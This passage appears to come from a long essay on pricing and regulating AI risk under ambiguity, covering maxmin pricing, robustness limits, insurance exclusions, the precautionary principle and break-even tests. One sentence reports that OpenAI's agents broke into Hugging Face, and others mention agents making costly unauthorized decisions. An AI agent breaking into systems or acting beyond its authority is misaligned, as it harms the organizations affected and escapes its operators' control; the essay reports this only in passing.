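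The statistician Howard Raiffa thought these people were making a mistake. A player who tosses a coin to decide which color to name has a 50 percent chance of winning from either urn. An insurer can't use this trick because it can only sell the policy, so it always loses if the unknown probability turns out to be high.

### Charging for the worst probability

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule for such choices in 1989. A person who follows it uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. She works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected result is highest. If she thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 25 to 75 red balls, a $100 bet on red is worth $25 at worst, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50, so she prefers that urn, as Ellsberg's players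 do.

For an insurer the worst probability is the highest one, so the rule sets the premium, before costs, at

$1,000 + (highest q in the set) × $1 million

If q could be anything from 0.1 to 2 percent, the expected loss is between $2,000 and $21,000, and the rule sets the premium at $21,000. The premium depends only on the top of the range, so an underwriter who thinks 0.1 percent is nearly certain and 2 percent barely conceivable charges the same as one who thinks the opposite. Raising the top of the range to 5 percent raises the premium to $51,000.

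The sceptic will reply that the range needs evidence too. An underwriter who could previously justify her premium by choosing any q can now do so by choosing any upper limit. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory allows this, because it derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices and does not require those choices to rest on data. Most American states forbid insurance rates that are excessive or inadequate, and a regulator can hardly apply that standard to a range that nobody has justified.

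An insurer can make the range easier to challenge by separating the evidence from its own caution. In *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, the insurer grades sets of probabilities by how confident it is in them, then uses a "cautiousness index" to decide which set to price from. An underwriter might have moderate confidence that q is between 0.5 and 1 percent, and high confidence that it is between 0.1 and 2 percent. If she charges for the worst case, the premium is $11,000 using the narrower range and $21,000 using the wider one. A customer can then ask for the evidence behind each grade. If he accepts the grades but not the price, he can look for a less cautious insurer.

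### What the data could have missed

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two American economists, proposed using data to limit the range. They adapted methods that engineers use to control machines they cannot model exactly. An insurer following their approach starts with a baseline model of its losses and protects itself only against alternative models that are hard to distinguish from the baseline using its data.

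To find out which alternatives qualify, imagine a statistician who receives a data set as long as the insurer's and has to decide which of two models produced it. Her average error rate is

½ × (chance of choosing the alternative when the baseline is true) + ½ × (chance of choosing the baseline when the alternative is true)

An error rate of 50 percent means the data are no better than a guess. A rate near zero means the data would almost certainly have revealed the alternative if it were true, so the insurer can ignore it. Suppose the insurer keeps every alternative with an error rate of at least 10 percent.

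The calculation is simple if losses follow a bell curve with a known spread and only the mean is in doubt. Let the alternative's mean be δ standard deviations above the baseline's. With n independent observations, the statistician's best method is to choose whichever mean is closer to the sample average. She is wrong if the average strays more than δ/2 towards the other mean, which happens 10 percent of the time when

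δ = 2.56/√n

After 100 observations, the insurer may allow for a mean up to about 0.26 standard deviations above the baseline. After 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.026. If ordinary losses average $1,000 per policy with a standard deviation of $2,000, these limits are $513 and $51 above the $1,000 baseline. Losses on single policies don't follow a bell curve, but the average over many independent policies roughly does, so the method works well for everyday claims.

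The 10 percent is a convention. An insurer that chose 5 percent could allow for 0.33 standard deviations after 100 observations. But it has to apply the same figure to every alternative, so an underwriter can't adjust it to suit the loss she fears.

Hansen and Sargent's limit has a serious gap because it does not constrain claims about a future regime change. The calculation assumes that the alternative was already true when the data came in, so it restrains an underwriter who says that losses have already become worse, but it allows any prediction of a future shift, however far-fetched. Applying the limit to a claim that the next model will make losses worse would require observations of that model, and n would be the number of independent tests that resemble real use.

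### Common shocks and heavy tails

Common shocks weaken the limit because policies that fail together provide fewer independent observations. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of ρ, then n policies provide as much information about the mean as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 1 percent, 10,000 policies are worth 99 independent ones, and the allowed increase goes back up from 0.026 to 0.26 standard deviations. Adding more policies can never raise the effective number above 100.

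The effect on the $1 million loss is larger. Suppose the baseline q is 0.1 percent and the statistician counts these losses. The highest value of q that still gives her an error rate of 10 percent depends on whether the loss strikes companies separately or all at once.

| Record | How the $1 million loss strikes | Highest q allowed | Expected loss at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million policy-years | Each company independently | 0.108% | $2,080 |
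| 10,000 policy-years | Each company independently | 0.2% | $3,000 |
| 122 years, any number of policies | All companies at once | 2% | $21,000 |
| 5 years, any number of policies | All companies at once | 28% | $280,000 |

The data would narrow the underwriter's range of 0.1 to 2 percent to a small fraction of its width if losses were independent, but five years of data don't narrow it at all for a common shock. An insurer that combined this limit with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule could charge $280,000. It would need 122 years with the same shared model just to bring the top of the range down to 2 percent. The dark matter measure in finance reflects the same difficulty.

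Heavy tails make expected losses hard to estimate even when losses are independent. Under an alternative in which one policy in 100,000 suffers a $100 million loss each year, the expected loss per policy rises by $1,000. Yet 10,000 policy-years would contain no such loss 90 percent of the time, so the statistician's error rate is 45 percent. A loss ten times larger and ten times rarer adds the same $1,000 and is even harder to detect. When losses have no maximum, no amount of data can put an upper limit on their average.

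Capping the payout solves the problem of heavy tails but not that of common shocks. With a cap of $1 million and 10,000 independent policy-years, the largest hidden loss that passes the 10 percent test adds about $161 per policy.

### What actuaries do

Actuaries seldom use either rule. Hogarth and Kunreuther asked professional actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probability of a breakdown was ambiguous than when it was well specified.

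Part of this increase is justified. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 independent policies and everyone agrees that each has a 20 percent chance of a claim. The insurer should expect 200 claims, with a standard deviation of about 13. If one expert says 10 percent and an equally credible one says 30 percent, the average is still 200, but the actual number will probably be near 100 or near 300. Disagreement about the probability acts like a common shock, because an expert who is wrong about one policy is wrong about them all. It raises the standard deviation to about 101, so the insurer needs more capital.

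Competition gives insurers another good reason to add a charge. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe the "winner's curse", in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. Suppose the true value of q is 1 percent and five insurers make independent estimates, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The lowest of the five will average 0.33 percent, so the winner's estimate of its expected loss will average $4,333 per policy, when the true figure is $11,000. An insurer can correct for this if it knows how widely estimates vary and how many competitors it has, and a regulator could check both.

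Neither reason explains why the actuaries also charged more for ambiguity when all the computers would break down together or not at all. In that case the insurer is in effect making one large bet. Standard economic theory predicts no extra charge, because under that theory only the average probability of losing the bet matters. The actuaries may have added one because they have to defend their prices to colleagues, and a higher price is easier to defend when nobody knows the odds.

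Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, quote some of the actuaries' calculations. For a 35 percent chance of losing $100,000, one actuary charged the expected loss of $35,000 when the probability was well specified. When the probability was ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation, and charged $43,750. Another, given an ambiguous 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, divided the expected loss of $1,000 by 0.7 and rounded up to $1,450. The second example is weaker evidence that actuaries charge more for ambiguity, because they often divide by a figure like 0.7 to cover expenses and profit.

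Kunreuther and colleagues found that underwriters and reinsurers were also averse to ambiguity. An insurer may therefore charge for ambiguity more than once, because an underwriter may not realize that the actuary's figure already includes an allowance for it. In the worked example, the expected loss at the middle of the 0.1 to 2 percent range is $11,500. Adding 25 percent for ambiguity raises this to $14,375, and adding another 25 percent raises it to almost $18,000.

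Even so, a 25 percent surcharge is far smaller than the 83 percent that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would add to the $11,500, but the sceptic's complaint still applies to it. Hogarth and Kunreuther report that a method in actuaries' textbooks multiplies the expected loss by one plus a factor for ambiguity, but that the literature does not discuss how to choose the factor. Another textbook method adds a multiple of the standard deviation, with little guidance on choosing the multiple. An insurer may therefore be able to justify the 25 percent only by saying that it seemed reasonable.

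Ambiguity can also produce very large price gaps. In the early 1990s, few American insurers would cover leaks from underground fuel tanks, so states set up funds to cover them. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that these funds charged 10 percent of what commercial insurers would have charged for similar risks. Gasoline taxes helped finance the funds, so the gap doesn't prove that the insurers' prices were ten times too high.

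### Letting one group imagine and another group price

Each of these methods assumes the insurer already knows which event it is worried about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI poses a problem beyond Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can list all the events that might need a probability. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

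Their model is a form the US government sends to insurers as part of its terrorism insurance program. The 2024 version described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, but did not have to state what premium they would charge.

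Carpenter and colleagues add a probability to this exercise and repeat it. An agency writes a story and sends it to the underwriters, who return a yearly frequency and an average loss. The agency combines these with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another story. The expected loss is then

(frequency × size of observed losses) + (frequency × size of imagined losses)

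which has the same form as $1,000 + q × $1 million. One of their own stories has five steps, beginning with a terrorist who asks an AI model for a cheap poison and ending with 5,000 passengers in contaminated New York subway cars. The detail helps, because an underwriter can ask how likely each step is and where someone could interrupt the chain.

They calculate how much an analyst underestimates the expected loss if she does not take part. If she would have noticed a danger anyway with probability π, she misses on average

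(1 − π) × frequency × size

With π at 30 percent, a frequency of 1 percent and a loss of $1 million, that comes to $7,000 per policy. But this assumes the underwriters' estimate is correct. If the true frequency is 0.1 percent, she has missed only $700, and the underwriters have overestimated by $9,000. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" when the catastrophe has not happened. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, which a sceptic would dispute.

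They also consider stories that frighten people too much. Keeping the underwriters separate from the story writers should help, since someone who did not write a story has less reason to believe it and can give it a probability close to zero. To prove that this improves the estimates, they assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest losses.

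Premiums may also depend on how many kinds of catastrophe the writers think of. In the model, the agency averages stories about the same kind of danger but adds up the different kinds, so a new kind can raise the total but never lower it. If underwriters are reluctant to write any figure below 0.1 percent, twenty implausible kinds of $1 million catastrophe will add $20,000 to the premium.

The procedure restrains an underwriter somewhat, because she has to price a fixed text. She cannot redefine the feared event after a year in which it doesn't happen, and a customer can see which story each part of the premium pays for. But the probability is still a guess, even if it is better documented. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to test their idea is to try it and see whether managers and policymakers find it useful, but people can find an estimate useful even when it is wrong.

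An insurer could test the underwriters more directly by mixing in disguised accounts of events whose frequency it knows, much as researchers test an audit by planting faults. It could also send the same story to several groups of underwriters that do not talk to one another. If their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 5 percent, the insurer would have good evidence that the underwriters did not know the probability.

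### Refusing, capping and charging more

Many insurers have responded to AI without estimating a probability. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for American insurers, issued new standard exclusions that took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, form CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation from general liability coverage if they arise from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only the defamation-type claims, and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products and finished work. Insurers can choose whether to attach these forms.

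Other exclusions go further. CSIS reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation alone could remove cover. Another National Law Review article points out that AI is now inside much of the software businesses use every day, which gives such wording a very wide reach. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, though AIG, one of the largest, said it had no current plans to use its own.

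CSIS describes an industry comparison of 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, 9 had limited cover and 13 had cover available. Cyber insurers have been more willing to pay. Reuters found in August 2026 that they were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI, though some were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organizations, and for expensive decisions that an agent makes while working as designed.

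Leung and colleagues found that policies expressly covering AI tend to focus on particular risks, such as a model losing accuracy over time or a deepfake of an executive. They compared the coverage that insurers advertise, but the actual contracts may cover less.

Refusing cover requires the least knowledge, because an insurer that excludes AI does not have to estimate q or the size of the loss. The customer keeps the whole risk. The unfalsifiability objection has less force here, because the insurer isn't charging anyone for a shift it can't demonstrate. But if it removes cover that the old premium paid for and leaves the premium unchanged, it has raised its price without justifying an estimate. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, which suggests that many customers had been getting this cover free.

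Exclusions also prevent insurers from learning about AI losses. If no policy pays for these losses, none will appear in the claims files, however many occur, and in five years a sceptic could mistake their absence for evidence of safety.

An insurer that caps its payout still has to estimate how often it will pay, but doesn't need to know how bad the worst loss could be. A sublimit caps the payout for one kind of claim. For example, a policy might pay up to $10 million for most cyber losses but only $500,000 for those involving AI. A cap on each policy does not protect the insurer from the $1 billion common shock in the worked example, so it also needs a cap on the total payout from one event. If that cap were $100 million, the yearly cost of capital would fall from $50,000 to $5,000 per policy, but each customer would get only $100,000 in a common shock.

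Charging more is the only one of these responses in which the insurer covers the whole feared loss, and it requires estimates of both q and the size of the loss. Charging too much can also lead to claims that seem to justify the price. Suppose half the customers have a q of 0.1 percent, half have a q of 2 percent, and each customer knows his own q. An insurer that can't tell them apart would break even, before costs, at $11,500. If it charges $21,000 to be safe, the customers with the lower q will probably leave, and the claims of those who stay will average $21,000. The loss record then seems to support the worst-case price, although it was far too high for half of the original customers.

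### Who pays above the cap

When a loss exceeds the cap, the insured company has to pay the rest, whether it is an AI developer or a developer's customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than the billions at stake in lawsuits against developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have looked into "captives", insurance companies that a firm sets up and funds to cover itself. A captive sets money aside for losses, but passes the risk to another company only if it buys reinsurance.

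A company whose AI agent causes damage can't expect to recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says that other developers offer comparable terms. Several developers promise to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination, fraud or an agent's unauthorized actions.

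Suppose a small company's AI agent does $10 million of damage to another business. The company has a policy with a $1 million cap, $2 million of its own assets, and a contract that limits its claim against the agent's developer to the $60,000 it paid in fees. Even if the company hands over all of this, the other business recovers only $3.06 million and loses $6.94 million. If the policy excluded AI damage, the other business would lose another $1 million. A higher premium would have helped the other business only if the policy also had a higher cap.

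CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once, modeled on the one for nuclear accidents. Taxpayers would then bear some of the losses that private insurers will not. The government would still have to decide how much to charge for the backstop, and it would have no better record than the insurers have on which to base the price.

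## When does precaution justify a restriction without losses to point to?

Governments can also restrict whatever might cause a loss that nobody has seen. Environmental treaties often defend such restrictions with a precautionary principle, which allows or requires protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The strongest of its many versions could support almost any restriction, just as sceptics complain that an unobserved shift could support almost any premium.

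### Weak and strong forms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions of the principle. Governments adopted the weaker one in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It forbids them to cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the stronger one at the 1998 Wingspread conference. It calls for precautions against a threat of harm even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

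Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves, because regulations can also cause harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

The weak version of the precautionary principle has some force in the dispute about AI, because it rules out the argument that a regulator must wait for losses before acting. But it covers only cost-effective measures, and a regulator can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of q, the yearly probability of the $1 million loss in the worked example.

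Under the strong version, a developer would have to prove that its agents will not cause that loss. No loss record can prove this, since even 299 years without a common shock only lower the upper bound on q to 1 percent. A restriction that stays until the developer proves it would never end, so the unfalsifiability objection fully applies.

### Catastrophe on both sides

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the remedy. Suppose a regulator bans AI agents because a fault in a shared model might ruin thousands of companies. Someone else can imagine that criminals keep using agents, banks without them can't keep up, and the payment system collapses. Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite,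 which faces the objection that a different god might punish the same belief.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in general. He argued that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, and that people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

Requiring a minimum of evidence rules out the most far-fetched dangers. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. But as Steel points out, a minimum doesn't help when the dangers of the precaution also meet it. One defender of the principle argued that when doctors give antibiotics before surgery, the only relevant danger is infection. Steel replied that doctors have no good reason to ignore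 resistant bacteria, which excessive use of antibiotics encourages. Likewise, a regulator considering the harm AI agents might do to companies has no good reason to ignore the harm companies might suffer without them.

### When should a regulator act on the worst case?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four conditions for using it:

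- nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the feared outcomes are realistic.

A common shock from AI agents meets the first condition, since five clean years are compatible with any q up to 45 percent. The second is harder to meet because a year's ban in the worked example costs each company $20,000 in lost work, which most companies would care about. Whether a $1 million loss is unacceptable, as the third requires, depends on who suffers it, since it could close a small firm but not a large bank. The forged-invoice claim is realistic enough to meet the fourth because people can test its mechanism, while "a catastrophic loss could come at any time" is too vague to assess.

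If the feared outcome is human extinction, the third condition is easily met and most of the dispute is about the fourth. Similarly, Gardiner thinks people disagree about whether his conditions apply to climate change, rather than about the principle.

Partial measures raise a further problem for maximin. Suppose a rule costs each company $4,000 a year and halves the risk of the $1 million loss. A company could pay for the rule and still suffer the loss, so its worst outcome is a loss of $1,004,000 with the rule, compared with $1 million without it. The rule therefore fails under maximin, however likely the loss is.

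Minimax regret, another decision method that needs no probabilities, gives the opposite answer. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. A company's regret is at most $4,000 if it adopts the rule, but $996,000 if it doesn't and the rule would have prevented the loss. Minimax regret therefore supports the rule, and would support it at any cost up to $500,000 a year, even if q were one in a billion.

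The encyclopedia gives an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the two rules also conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and a chemical might save it, make no difference or fail, but will certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin requires leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is a dead lake with a harmful chemical in it, while minimax regret requires adding the chemical. A regulator who can choose between these rules after seeing their results has another way to justify whatever she already wanted to do.

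Gardiner avoids much of this trouble because his conditions limit maximin to easy cases. Steel objects that several rules lead to the same choice in those cases, so the cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. Sunstein objects that everyone already accepts cheap measures that are sure to prevent a catastrophe.

### Proportionality and consistency

Steel's answer to the dilemma is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk. He develops it into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires regulators to prefer the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

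Suppose a regulator adopts the version of the precautionary principle that requires only a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. The forged invoice gives her a reason to restrict agents. A total ban may fail the consistency test, because there is also a plausible mechanism by which defenders without AI could lose to attackers who have it. Requiring a clerk to approve large payments passes the test easily, since it is hard to see how that could cause a catastrophe. It is also cheaper than a ban, so it does better on Steel's second requirement.

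Consistency also requires the regulator to hold the shift to the same standard of evidence as the dangers of her ban. If she raises the standard to exclude those dangers, a shift with no known mechanism would not justify any restriction. But she can't tell from Steel's requirements whether $4,000 per company is too much to pay for a clerk, because that depends on how much risk the clerk removes.

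### Can the value of prevention be infinite?

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. He showed that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to protect itself against a catastrophe, however improbable.

The argument begins with the fact that a dollar is worth more to someone who has lost nearly everything. Write C for future consumption as a fraction of today's. In a standard economic model, and leaving out any discount for time, the value today of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is the average of

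C^(−η)

where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is now. If consumption falls to a hundredth, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much.

Suppose a fall to a tenth has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution to the average |
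|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 |

Each row contributes ten times as much as the one above it, so the total has no limit. If the size of the fall followed a bell curve, the probabilities would eventually shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Weitzman showed that people who must estimate the spread of outcomes from a limited record shouldn't use a bell curve. Their uncertainty about the spread makes the tail fatter, and the average is then infinite for any finite record.

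This is the formal version of the complaint that an unobserved shift can justify any restriction. Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless in practice and that some limit on the worst outcome would make it finite. But the answer then depends largely on the limit, so someone who wants a stricter rule can justify it just by imagining a worse outcome. If the table stops at its third row, the total is 11.1, and two more rows raise it to 1,111.

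William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, people would give up almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, and they don't behave that way. He warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about improbable dangers.

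Nordhaus's conditions fail for an insurer that caps its payout at $1 million, because its loss can't exceed that amount. A government can't cap the damage to society so easily, so the theorem gives governments reason not to assume a thin tail just because the record contains no disasters. But it doesn't show what they should do. Manson's objection applies here too, because if a restriction has its own small chance of ruin, the expected loss may be infinite with or without it, and comparing the two is meaningless.

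### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. They think forecasters have no sound basis for these estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ enormously.

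Their evidence is a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasting specialists. The top quarter of AI experts gave at least 12 percent, over 100 times as much as the bottom quarter of forecasting specialists.

Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. If they forecast events of every likelihood from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the perfect one gets the better score under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

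These numbers are so large because very few of the events are rare enough for the two forecasts to differ. The mistake is easier to catch if she forecasts only rare events. If she gives each of a hundred separate dangers a 1 percent chance per year, even five years in which none of them happens is strong evidence against her forecast. An insurer can run this check on many small dangers, but nobody can run it on a single catastrophe.

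Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to private companies. They argue that governments need a better justification, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This supports holding a ban to a higher standard than an insurance premium, since a customer can look for another insurer but can't opt out of a law.

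In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience instead, meaning measures taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. They expect most resilience measures to help however AI develops, but admit that some, such as promoting openly available models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

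The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* returned to the question in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The essay concedes that precaution is sometimes warranted but says that precaution needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does. It points out that software makers and defenders dealt with early internet worms by improving browsers, operating systems and the way they fixed flaws, without restricting access to computers. It also acknowledges that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines.

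Resilience is a good response to a shift that begins with losses people can survive and learn from, but a weaker one to a shock that hits many people at once before defenses are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate that risk.

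### Does radical uncertainty favor going ahead?

From the same lack of knowledge, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) drew the bolder conclusion in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that society should go ahead with AI. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He still supported research on making AI safe.

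The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being unable to predict something is no reason to expect it to go well. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would be radically uncertain about it and right to worry. The chance that the aliens wanted to kill everyone wouldn't be 1 percent just because that was one of a hundred possible motives someone could list.

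History gives no clear answer, because people can choose which precedents to use. Alexander noted that none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but that each time a more intelligent species of early human appeared, it replaced the one before. The first precedent suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 percent.

Alexander made a similar mistake when he wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. Suppose an underwriter has no idea whether the first shift will come from a forged invoice, a faulty update or a stolen password. She can't give all three a 50 percent chance, because at most one of them can come first. Ignorance alone doesn't support a q of 50 percent any more than a q of zero, so Alexander's own 33 percent estimate for extinction has to rest on his reasons for it.

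Cowen's better argument is that there is no option of keeping things as they are. He expected the long stability most Americans had lived in to end whether or not AI advanced, so for him the question was whether people would get some benefit from the upheaval. If he is right, a regulator can't treat a ban as a return to safety. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads him charitably as saying that civilization depends on taking an optimistic view of uncertainty and letting people act. That policy is defensible for inventions whose failures people can recover from, but Cowen gave no evidence that AI is one of them.

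### The break-even test

A regulator can avoid estimating q by asking how high q would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. The rule in the worked example costs $4,000 per policy a year and removes half the risk of a $1 million loss, so it saves an average of 0.5 × q × $1 million. The saving equals the cost when

q = $4,000 ÷ (0.5 × $1 million) = 0.8%

The rule is worth having whether q is 2 percent or 5 percent, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is right. To defeat the case for the rule, the sceptic has to show only that q is below 0.8 percent, not that it is zero.

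This also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Five years without a common shock can't show whether q is above the threshold, because that record is compatible with values far above and far below it. The test with 1,000 forged invoices could, because a clean result would lower the underwriter's estimate to 0.1 percent. The rule would then prevent only $500 of losses per policy, and dropping it would save $3,500 per policy. Across 1,000 companies that is $3.5 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

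The threshold depends on the other figures, and people can argue about those too.

| Assumption | Rule pays for itself if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.8% |
| The rule removes only 10 percent of the risk | 4% |
| The loss is $100,000 | 8% |
| The loss also costs outsiders $4 million | 0.16% |
| The loss is $100 million | 0.008% |

The last row shows the test's main weakness. An advocate who can choose the size of the loss can lower the threshold until almost any rule passes, and if that loss is extinction, the threshold for most rules is close to zero. The test is useful only if there is also evidence for the size of the loss and for the share of the risk that the rule removes, as the five-part test of a shift claim requires.

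A regulator may also want to give extra weight to bad outcomes. If she counts a $1 million loss as $2 million because it would bankrupt many of the companies, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Weighting losses this way also keeps the regulator's caution separate from her estimate of q.

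### A premium, a cap on autonomy and a ban

Measures against the same shift can differ greatly in what happens if the shift never comes. For example, an insurer might add $10,000 to each premium, a regulator might require a clerk to approve large payments at a cost of $4,000 per company, or the regulator might ban agents for a year at a cost of $20,000.

| | Higher premium | Cap on autonomy | Ban |
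|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even q | 1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| How to reverse it | Lower the price at the next renewal | Change the agents' settings and reassign the clerks | Rebuild systems and rehire staff |
| Who pays if no shift is coming | Insured companies | Companies that use agents | Those companies and the people they serve |
| Who pays if the shift comes | The insurer up to its cap, then companies and victims | The same people, but half as often | Victims of agents that escape the ban |
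| What evidence still arrives | Claims and near misses | Payments that clerks stop | Tests, but no claims from legal use |

The ban's break-even point accounts for the $1,000 of ordinary losses the ban would also prevent. The premium's break-even point is the q at which the extra charge is fair, since a higher price doesn't reduce the risk unless the insurer rewards safer customers.

A cap on autonomy produces better evidence than a ban, because each forged invoice that a clerk stops is a near miss the regulator can count. Under a ban, a year without losses would be no evidence about the agents, and supporters could credit the ban with preventing a catastrophe that was never going to happen. The clerk will also catch ordinary mistakes and fraud, so part of the $4,000 is well spent even if no shift is coming.

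Temporary restrictions can also outlast the fear that prompted them. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Waiting to impose a restriction can be irreversible, because nobody can recall a powerful model after its developer has published it for anyone to download. *Radical Optionality* argues for policies that keep options open because nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do. This argument favors a restriction only if lifting it later would be easier than undoing the harm it prevents. A requirement for a clerk's approval easily meets this condition, but a long ban may not if the companies that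 know how to run agents safely close in the meantime.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date partly answers sceptics who fear that years without losses will never count in favor of lifting a rule. If the $4,000-a-year rule ends after two years, it costs each company at most $8,000 if it turns out to be unnecessary, and the regulator has to make her case again to extend it.

But governments often renew temporary laws. Congress created its terrorism insurance program in 2002 to last three years, then extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. There may have been good reasons each time, but legislators can renew an expiring law without saying what evidence would change their minds. A regulator who renews a rule every two years on the grounds that the shift is still coming is doing what RMS did when it moved its hurricane forecast forward each year.

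A date can also be too early. In the example with ten generations of models, each safe generation made the next more likely to cross the threshold. A rule that lapses after a quiet period could end just before the release it was meant for. The regulator would do better to relax the rule for a particular model and apply it again when a new model replaces that one.

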